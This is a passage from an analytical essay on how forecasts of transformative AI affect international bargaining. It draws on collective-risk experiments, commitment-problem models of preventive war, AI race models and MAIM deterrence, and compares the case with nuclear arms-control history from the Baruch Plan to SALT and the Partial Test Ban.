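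Uncertainty of this kind might do less damage to talks between two large powers. If two players held the same total and had also raised €100, each would have €70 left. Another euro would then save its giver about €1.58, so it would be worth paying. The collapse in the laboratory is therefore a better warning for talks among many states than for talks between the United States and China.

Governments could all agree to the same compute cap, say 10^24 operations, without knowing whether dangerous systems need ten times more compute or ten times less. Barrett and Dannenberg think this kind of uncertainty about where the danger begins helps explain why countries agree on climate goals and then fail to act on them.

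### When the end could come at any time

Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, made the date uncertain instead. They kept Milinski's 90% risk but did not mention climate change to the players. Each player started with 40 units of an experimental currency, and the target was 120. The game lasted ten rounds on average in all three versions, and the players knew this.

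| Version | Groups of six | When the game ended |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 12 | After round 10 |
| Low uncertainty | 14 | From round 8, with a one-in-three chance after each round |
| High uncertainty | 15 | From round 6, with a one-in-five chance after each round |

Eight of the 12 groups that knew the end date reached the target. Groups with low uncertainty about the date did about as well, while those with high uncertainty succeeded less often. With so few groups, chance may explain some of that drop. In the study's simulations, success hardly changed with uncertainty.

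The players' behaviour changed more clearly. The less certain they were of the end date, the more they contributed in the first five rounds. This was sensible, because a group that contributed 12 units a round, the pace needed to finish in ten rounds, would run out of time in 59% of games with high uncertainty. To be sure of finishing in time, it would have to contribute 20 of a possible 24 units a round. A government that sets its pace by the average forecast also risks running out of time.

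With a known deadline, groups gave slightly less in the second half of the game and caught up in the last round. Simulated players in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012) also put off contributing for as long as they could. So an uncertain date discourages parties from saving concessions for the end, but it also makes it easier to run out of time.

Axelrod argues that cooperation lasts better when nobody knows which round is the last. An uncertain end therefore helps governments keep a deal they already have, but it can hurt them when they have to complete something before the end, such as a verification system.

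Uncertainty about the date also made contributions less equal, and fewer players gave exactly their fair share. In the successful groups, players tended to give more after the others had given more, a pattern that was absent when the deadline was known. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that reciprocity helps groups succeed when the date is uncertain. But they did not assign players to reciprocate, so players may have reciprocated because their group was already doing well.

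Because the average length never changed, this experiment tests the effect of making the date less certain, not of making it nearer. It therefore can't show whether governments are most willing to negotiate when transformative AI is neither very near nor very far away.

### From students to states

The players in Brussels were university students, and in Milinski's game each had only €40 at stake. Unlike real negotiations, such experiments let researchers change one condition and keep the others the same, so they can show that an unknown target harms cooperation more than an unknown loss does. But they can't show how large either effect would be for governments, which have expert advisers, face pressure from companies and voters, and can lose far more than €40.

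Governments also have options that these players lacked. They can talk for months before committing themselves, pay each other to join, and punish those that don't cooperate. All of these might make agreement easier than it was in the laboratory.

The students had an advantage, though, because the researchers told everyone in the group the exact chance that the game would end after each round. No one can give governments such a figure for transformative AI. Governments would have to decide whose forecast to believe, and a government may choose the one that improves its bargaining position.

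## Can states bargain when one may soon gain a decisive lead?

In those laboratory games, no player could suddenly become much stronger than the rest, but AI may give one government a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to impose terms on its rivals. A government that expects such a lead can promise to keep today's terms, but both sides know it will be able to demand better ones later. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will have reason to break it.

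### A promise that the stronger state would break

Fearon (1995) used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain preventive war, which a declining state starts before its rival grows stronger. Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year and have a discount factor δ of 0.9. The prize is then worth 10 in total. Either state can fight for permanent control of it, but fighting destroys a tenth of its value, so the winner gets 9.

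The declining state has a 60% chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to it. Next year its chance drops to 10% and stays there. From then on, the rising state has to offer only what its rival could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The most the rising state can do to prevent a war is to give up the whole prize this year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81

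to the declining state, so it fights.

Both states would have preferred a permanent deal that gave the declining state 58% of the prize to fighting. The deal would be worth 5.8 to the declining state and 4.2 to the rising state, while fighting gives them 5.4 and 3.6. But from next year the rising state could cut its rival's share to 9%, and the rival would have to accept. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would get later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. It may do so even when both sides agree exactly about each other's strength and aims.

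If its chance of winning fell only to 55%, waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.55 × 9 = 5.46, slightly more than fighting. In this example, a drop of about six percentage points in one year is enough to cause a war.

A much larger decline can be peaceful if it is slow. Suppose a declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 60% to 10%, by five points a year. The rising state can keep the peace by giving it 94.5% of the prize in the first year, 90% in the second and so on down to 54% in the tenth. After that, the rising state has to give only 9% a year.

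In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell derives a general rule from cases like these. Bargaining breaks down when one side's gain in strength from one period to the next is worth more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, peace saves 1. When the declining state's chance of winning drops to 10%, the rising state's payoff from fighting goes from 3.6 this year to 8.1 next year. Next year's 8.1 is worth 7.29 today, so the gain is 3.69, which is more than peace saves, and bargaining breaks down. When the chance drops only to 55%, the gain is less than 0.05.

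These figures assume that the rising state makes every offer. If the declining state made them instead, waiting would be worth up to 2.71 in the first case and 6.36 in the second. The results would be the same, but a war would require a drop of about 17 points.

### When the date of the shift is unknown

Suppose now that the drop from 60% to 10% happens when transformative AI arrives, and that the chance of arrival in any year is h. If AI has not arrived by next year, the declining state can still fight for 5.4. Waiting is then worth at most

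1 + 0.9 × [0.9h + 5.4(1 − h)] = 5.86 − 4.05h.

This is at least 5.4 as long as h is below about 11%, which puts the median arrival more than 5.7 years away. If the median is nearer, the declining state would rather fight now. This threshold depends heavily on how destructive the fighting would be.

| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Peace is possible if the median arrival is more than |
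|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 years away |
| 30% | 3.4 years away |
| 50% | 1.9 years away |
| 70% | 0.7 years away |
| 81% or more | Any date |

In this model, a near date prevents agreement even if the two governments could draft and verify a treaty overnight. This supports the middling-horizon hypothesis's claim that a near date hinders agreement, but not its claim that a distant date does too, because in the model a distant date never makes a deal harder.

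A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely belong in the last row, so neither should want one even if it expected to fall far behind. Sabotaging a data centre would destroy much less. If a government thought it could stop a rival's AI programme that way without starting a wider war, its situation would be closer to the first row.

### A longer future makes it worse

In the repeated games that Axelrod studied, a longer future helps states keep a deal. When one state expects to lose power, a longer future makes a deal harder to keep, because that state would have to live with the worse terms for longer. In an experiment published in 2011, Tingley tested this with students who bargained in pairs over a prize worth 1 a round. Player A proposed a division, and player B could accept or reject it. If B rejected it, each player paid 0.2 and a lottery decided who would own the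 prize for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning that lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in every later one.

Tingley compared two versions of the game, with 36 players each. After every round, the chance of another round was 0.3 in one version and 0.7 in the other. In theory, B should reject every first offer when that chance is 0.7, but should accept an offer of 73% of the prize when it is 0.3. Each player played with eleven partners and then repeated the whole sequence. The table shows how often players rejected the first offer in the second sequence.

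| Size of first offer to B | Rejected, 0.7 chance of another round | Rejected, 0.3 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 63% | 51% |
| At least half the prize | 61% | 45% |
| At least 70% of the prize | 61% | 35% |

The difference across all offers could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference for generous offers is clear. Experience seems to matter, since players rejected about the same share of all offers in both versions the first time they played. Theory predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size. Players with a 0.3 chance of continuing should have agreed almost every time, yet they rejected half of all first offers, perhaps partly because those offers averaged 63% of the prize instead of 73%.

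*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* reports two later experiments in which people also rejected offers when they expected the other side to gain bargaining power.

The shift in Tingley's experiment always came in the second round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a shift moves closer. The chance of another round was also the chance that the shift would happen at all. For AI talks, the result is mainly a reason to worry about the period after transformative AI arrives. If AI left one government stronger for decades, the other would have more reason to act beforehand than if AI ended all dealings between them, in which case neither would have to accept worse terms afterwards.

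### Would a government attack a rival's AI programme?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Burdette and Demelash published by the American research institute RAND, examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to rivals, and what conditions would make this more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarised the paper's answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It saw a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because warning leaders how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason to attack.

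RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. In the example above, doubt makes peace easier. If leaders saw only an even chance that transformative AI would change the balance of power, peace would be possible with a median arrival as near as 2.7 years away, compared with 5.7 years if they were certain it would.

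The historical evidence is mixed on how often fear of a rival's growing power leads to war. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. In 1914, German leaders were more willing to risk a general war because they feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stay out of Austria's conflict with Serbia. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could foresee losing that monopoly but did not attack the Soviet Union.

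These cases suggest that governments would take more risks in a crisis that started over something else if transformative AI were near. A deliberate attack without a prior crisis seems less likely, at least between nuclear powers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to stop either side from pulling ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a situation in which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

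Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would address the commitment problem. Fearon observes that a declining state wouldn't need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. MAIM is meant to make that later threat believable, so that neither side has to rely on the other's promises.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think the proposal deserves study, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead looked imminent. But they expect it to buy time at best, because AI also advances through better algorithms and chips. Developers may eventually be able to train advanced systems without the huge data centres that make easy targets. Defences will probably improve as well. If AI systems could find and fix their own security flaws, covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working, which would leave missiles as the only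 threat. One government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system inside.

They also point out that MAIM works only if both governments already believe the threat. A government that expects transformative AI in thirty years may see no reason why anyone would bomb a data centre over it and ignore the threat. Deterrence would therefore be least reliable between governments with very different timelines.

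The cost of deterrence is another difficulty. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if maintaining the forces to deter a rival indefinitely would cost more than trying once to remove the threat. A government that had to keep finding new ways into its rival's data centres could face this choice every year.

Some critics would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI its rivals develop, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the example, better defences would help because a state's chance of winning would fall less when its rival got ahead.

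### How likely is a decisive lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that no state is likely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength still depends heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast factories could build them.

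Rivals can also catch up. Copying an advance is often cheaper than making it, for instance by training a model on the answers of a better one. Rivals may also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the highest level would stop the most determined state attackers.

The main counterargument is that AI systems may start to improve AI themselves, which could turn a head start of a few months into a very large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no government would have a decisive lead. They don't regard any of these points as conclusive.

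Slow diffusion and fast imitation affect bargaining differently, though both are often cited as reasons not to worry about a decisive lead. If armies and industries take a decade to make use of AI, the balance of power shifts gradually, and the example shows that two states can bargain successfully during a gradual shift.

Imitation helps only if rivals catch up before the leader can use its advantage. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 10% next year, but returns to 60% the year after because it has copied the leader's technology. During its one strong year, the leader could get 8.1 by fighting and at most 5.14 by waiting, so it would attack. The declining state could foresee this and would have reason to strike first. The danger of a six-month lead therefore depends on how much the leader can do with it in six months.

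Doubts about a decisive lead also weaken the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff to 1 when both race, because a race makes accidents and war more likely, and to 3 for racing alone, because it may not bring dominance.

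Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back. It gets the same 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. States therefore need a further reason to hold back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to deterrence and cooperation to provide it. A RAND model of the same dilemma suggests that governments will keep having reasons to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks.

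### What rivals know about each other

Verification would show each government how far the other's AI development has progressed, but more information doesn't always make agreement easier. Powell points out that Britain moved towards war with Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take. More care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down, and the team with the highest skill minus care wins. In this model, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill.

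A simple case with two teams shows how this happens. Skill and care both range from 0 to 1, with every level of skill equally likely. The chance that the winner avoids a disaster equals the care it took, and each team values only its own safe victory. If neither team knows even its own skill, each chooses a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know each other's skill as well as their own, the weaker team takes no care, since it can't win otherwise. The stronger team can then take only as much care as its lead in skill without losing. That lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

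Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a less gloomy conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They keep the trade-off between care and speed, but the better performer is not certain to win. They call a race more decisive when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger if the two sides turn out to be far apart, because neither then gains much by cutting corners, but it increases the danger if their capabilities turn out to be close.

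Even the two-team case shows a little of both effects. A quarter of the time, the stronger team leads by more than 0.5 and can be more careful than it would have been without any information. The two models differ most when a small lead does not settle the race. When a small lead nearly settles it, Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race is more dangerous if everyone's capabilities are public than if each side knows only its own.

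If the American lead is only about seven months, as Finke estimates, inspections that revealed exactly where each side stood might encourage both to hurry. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a country had stayed within an agreed limit and keeping its test results confidential. However, neither model includes a treaty that punishes a state for racing, and an agreement may need information that is harmful in an unrestricted race to hold.

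### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

If knowing the likely winner makes agreement harder, governments might do better to settle the terms early. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan wrote that people choose rules behind a "veil of uncertainty" when they can't tell how the rules will affect them. A government that doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind has reason to choose terms it could accept in either position.

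Suppose two states race for a prize worth 10. The winner would get 8, the loser would get 1, and the race would waste 1. If each state has an even chance of winning, each expects 4.5 from the race and would prefer an equal split, which gives each 5.

That changes once one state looks likely to win. If both agree that the leader has an 80% chance, the race is worth 6.6 to the leader and 2.4 to its rival, so the leader would refuse an equal split. They could still agree on a division that gave the leader at least 66%, but the rival would have to accept terms based on a defeat that hasn't happened yet. If each state thinks its own chance of winning is above 57%, no division satisfies both.

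The United States may already be in the leader's position. A seven-month lead is very weak evidence of which country will be ahead in thirty years, but much stronger evidence of which will be ahead in two. Governments are therefore least certain who will win when transformative AI seems distant, which is also when they feel the least urgency. By the time they take the subject seriously, one of them may already expect to win. This gives some indirect support to the middling-horizon hypothesis, since there may be a period when the danger is near enough to worry both governments and the winner is still hard to predict.

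A confident leader might accept equal terms if winning were dangerous. Suppose an unrestricted race carried a risk that the winner would lose control of its AI and leave both states with nothing. If that risk were about 24%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would be indifferent between racing and an equal split. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, and suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. However, the leader has to believe in those risks, and evidence of them may come late.

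Signing early doesn't remove the commitment problem either. Once one state has pulled ahead, it could get 8 by abandoning a deal that gives it 5. An early agreement is more likely to last if it stops a large lead from forming, as a cap on training might.

A rising state can have its own reasons to accept such a limit. In the first example, it gets 3.6 when its sudden rise provokes a war, but it would get 4.6 if it could slow that rise to five points a year. Fearon gives a parallel from classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

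Handing over a source of strength also creates a commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. The war that followed was costly for both countries. Fearon argues that this danger is greatest when the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in power. A government could release advanced chips to a rival in small batches and stop if the rival broke its promises, but it could not take back a copy of its best AI model.

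## How did forecasts of the next weapon affect nuclear negotiations?

Between 1944 and 1975, American officials repeatedly had to guess when the Soviet Union would acquire the next nuclear weapon and decide whether to seek an agreement first. In four cases, we can compare what they expected, what they offered and what happened. Fearon blames much of the early Cold War deadlock on poor monitoring and hard bargaining, so forecasts matter here only if they had an effect beyond those two causes.

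### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan, 1946

In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, told US Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could build one in three or four years. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, they hoped to prevent an arms race through a free exchange of scientific information. An international organisation would oversee the exchange and have access to every atomic laboratory and plant in the world.

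General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the American nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, shows that Groves estimated about ten years in September 1945, 5 to 20 years in October and 15 to 20 years in November. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement.

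The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949. The table compares that date with several forecasts, including the official estimates collected in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 1947 or 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 | 2 years too late |
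| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| October 1946 | US intelligence analysts | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years too late |
| July 1948 | US intelligence analysts | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | Almost 4 years too late |

The size of Bush and Conant's error depends on the starting date. Four years from their memo was September 1948, but counting from the first American test gives July 1949, six weeks before the first Soviet test.

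Groves had access to more secrets than any other forecaster, including the fact that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. This misled him into believing that the Soviet Union could not find enough of its own, but uranium later turned out to be fairly common. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and thought the country's ruined economy could not support the effort. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but did not foresee how much Stalin would make the population sacrifice to overcome them.

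Intelligence analysts made a similar mistake even though they had better evidence. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year, and the only plausible use for that much calcium was to make uranium metal. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts discounted this because prewar geological surveys showed too little Soviet ore. Steury observes that their estimates became more precise but less accurate as they revised them.

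Gordin also noticed that people who said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was "five years" away were still saying so in 1947 and 1949. Forecasts with a constant hazard rate behave the same way, because the expected wait never gets shorter, but Soviet scientists were making progress that Washington couldn't see.

A short forecast did not always lead to an offer. In October 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes told colleagues that he would urge Truman to delay, according to another OSTI history. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Byrnes accepted Bush's plan for control in stages only after he found that the bomb gave him no advantage in talks with Moscow. A long forecast could still support an offer. A 1945 memorandum in the State Department's files put the Soviet bomb four to twenty years away. It argued that the United States should try to prevent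 an arms race even while it was ahead, because its monopoly would end within twenty years at the latest.

In a September 1945 memorandum to President Truman, Secretary of War Stimson suggested that the United States stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union would do the same. Zaidi and Dafoe think his approaching retirement may have made him bolder, because he could leave a legacy at little risk to himself. Officials near the end of their careers might therefore be unusually willing to negotiate, even though others would get most of the benefit.

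On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American proposal at the United Nations as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license or inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of the process, which would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

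An earlier draft offered the Soviet Union more protection by spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. In the bargaining models, this would have made the states' payoffs from a breakdown more equal.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed almost the reverse order. States would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice amounted to a veto.

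The long forecast probably made the American offer less generous. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch's team preferred no deal to a riskier one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. If a monopoly is worth the same amount every year and a government discounts at 5% a year, twenty years of monopoly are worth about 3.5 times as much as four. Most American policymakers also looked no more than about a decade ahead. Groves predicted a Soviet bomb later than that, while Bush and Conant predicted one sooner. This supports the claim that a distant date removes urgency.

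The monopoly was also worth less than these officials thought. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Secrecy kept the planners from knowing how few bombs there were, and kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from effectively challenging Groves's forecast.

Would a better forecast have produced an agreement? Zaidi and Dafoe doubt it, because there were several other reasons for the talks to fail:

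- **Distrust.** The two governments were already in dispute over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.
- **Inspection.** Groves told a Senate committee that inspectors would have to be able to go "into every man's house," as Time reported. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring thorough enough for Washington that Moscow would not have seen as a threat to its survival.
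- **The veto.** Baruch made this the centre of the dispute, but it is the weakest explanation. Critics such as Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, whatever the Security Council decided.

Inspection seems the most serious of these obstacles, because it could have blocked a deal even if both governments had expected the Soviet bomb in 1949. The forecast may have mattered more for which deals Washington considered. According to a New York Review of Books review of a history by McGeorge Bundy, nobody seriously considered letting the Soviet Union build some bombs and limiting the numbers on both sides. A government that expected a Soviet bomb within four years would have had more reason to propose this than one that expected it in twenty years.

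### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, and some scientists and officials responded by calling for a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon could be ten to a thousand times as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make one or whether it could work. Forecasters therefore had to guess both whether the weapon was possible and when a rival might have it.

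In October 1949, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought this could work without inspectors, because any country that built the bomb would have to test it and other countries would probably detect the test. McGeorge Bundy, who later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that this was very close to a thermonuclear test ban. It would have allowed both sides to continue theoretical work and required no access to Soviet territory.

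Violations would also have been discovered quickly. Truman announced the 1949 Soviet test 25 days after it happened. If detection takes a month, the formula for repeated games gives a discount factor δ of 0.94 when the median arrival date is only one year away. That is high enough to sustain a deal even in the earlier example where the payoff from cheating was 20.

Nobody presented the idea to Truman. On 31 January 1950 he met three advisers for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They nodded, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. He went ahead because he believed a rival could succeed, as the racing view predicts.

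By early 1952, the first American hydrogen bomb test was only months away. Bush realised that a ban could prevent the weapon only if it came into force before anyone had tested one, and he urged Acheson, by then Secretary of State, to seek an agreement. Bush also belonged to a State Department disarmament panel chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Bundy was the panel's secretary. The panel favoured postponing the test so that the next president could decide whether to propose a standstill to Moscow.

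Acheson would not try to change the plan for the hydrogen bomb test. He believed nobody could stop the project, which was going well technically and had strong political support, and Bundy thinks he was almost certainly right. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Some people had suggested waiting until after the presidential election, but Truman thought this would let politics affect national security. The test went ahead on 1 November 1952, three days before the vote.

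The length of the American lead depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the American test. Zaidi and Dafoe put it in November 1955, three years after the test. The 1953 device used some fusion but was much less powerful, while the 1955 one had a two-stage design like the American bomb's.

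The United States could probably have delayed its hydrogen bomb programme safely. The physicist Herbert York later compared the American and Soviet programmes and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still had time to catch up. Its much larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that any president who had waited would have suffered serious political damage at home when the Soviet test came.

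The hydrogen bomb does not fit easily with the middling-horizon hypothesis. In late 1949 the first test was three years away, and a simple ban without inspectors might have been ready before it took place. The date was therefore neither distant nor very near, but the U.S. government never examined the idea. By 1952, when Vannevar Bush pressed for it, hardly any time was left. A middling date may create an opportunity for agreement, but someone still has to propose one to decision-makers.

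Bundy blames this failure on secrecy, hostility between the scientists on either side of the debate, and the fear that followed the Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. Stalin might still have rejected a ban. The Soviet Union seems to have pursued its own hydrogen bomb without hesitation, and Bundy claims only that the United States should have explored the alternative.

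### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1975

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested such missiles on 16 August 1968, shortly before its planned announcement of arms talks with Moscow. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969, seven months before the United States deployed its first MIRVs.

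U.S. officials disagreed about how far behind the Soviet Union was in developing MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird described Soviet tests of a missile with three warheads as evidence of a growing threat to American missiles. CIA analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could aim those warheads separately. Either view could justify going ahead with American MIRVs. The United States had reason to hurry if the Soviet Union was close behind, and if it was years behind, MIRVs gave the United States an advantage that could offset the larger number of missiles the Soviet Union was building.

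In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. That month, American negotiators offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but only with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had long refused. Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests.

Each proposal suited the side that made it. A ban on tests would have kept the Soviet Union from testing MIRVs at all, while the United States had already been testing its own for more than a year and a half. A ban on production would have been almost impossible to check, because satellite images show how many missiles a country has but not how many warheads are inside them.

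The Americans deployed their first MIRVs in June 1970. The SALT I agreement on missiles, which the two countries signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers but not warheads. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, but the American lead in MIRVs made that imbalance easier to accept in Washington.

The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in about 1975, so the American lead lasted roughly five years. Because Soviet missiles were larger, they could carry more warheads, and American officials began to worry that their land-based missiles had become vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the SALT policy, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of MIRVs.

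Washington did not try harder for a ban partly because it expected to stay ahead, but the order of events mattered at least as much. A ban on testing would have been easiest to agree on before August 1968, when neither side had anything to give up, but SALT began fifteen months after that. Once one side had finished its tests, the two governments wanted different bans, and Moscow had most reason to reject the one that was simplest to verify.

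*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, presents SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on threats to their existence. The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate, but their agreement on missiles left out the most important new weapon. The treaty on missile defences they signed the same day is a better precedent. It limited a technology before either side had deployed it widely, and satellites could see the large radars and launch sites it covered.

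### The Partial Test Ban, 1958–1963

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in October 1958 and stalled over inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept only three.

Kennedy feared above all that nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 he warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He was particularly worried about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. Gordin notes that the Americans announced that test a few weeks in advance, a much better forecast than they had made of the first Soviet test in 1949.

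The two sides broke the deadlock over a test ban by exempting underground tests, which they could not agree on. The Soviet Union had rejected such a ban when the United States and Britain offered it in August 1962. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war that October. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Nikita Khrushchev accepted the narrower ban on 2 July. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in eleven days, after almost five years of earlier talks. The treaty took effect in October 1963.

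The American offer came two months before the Cuban crisis, so the crisis can't explain why Washington made it, though it may help explain why Khrushchev changed his mind. He also had other reasons. His quarrel with China was becoming public, and both superpowers had just completed large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping.

Kennedy's forecast explains why he wanted a treaty, but not why he got one in 1963. In a 1960 election debate, he warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. The treaty came after he had made a later forecast that put the danger further away. A sudden scare and terms that both sides could verify from their own territory seem to have mattered more than how soon he expected the danger.

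The narrower terms made the treaty quick to negotiate but weakened it. France and China refused to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after the ban took effect. The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the development of weapons. An AI agreement that covered only what governments can easily observe might be just as quick to negotiate but leave most of the competition unrestricted.

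### What four cases can show

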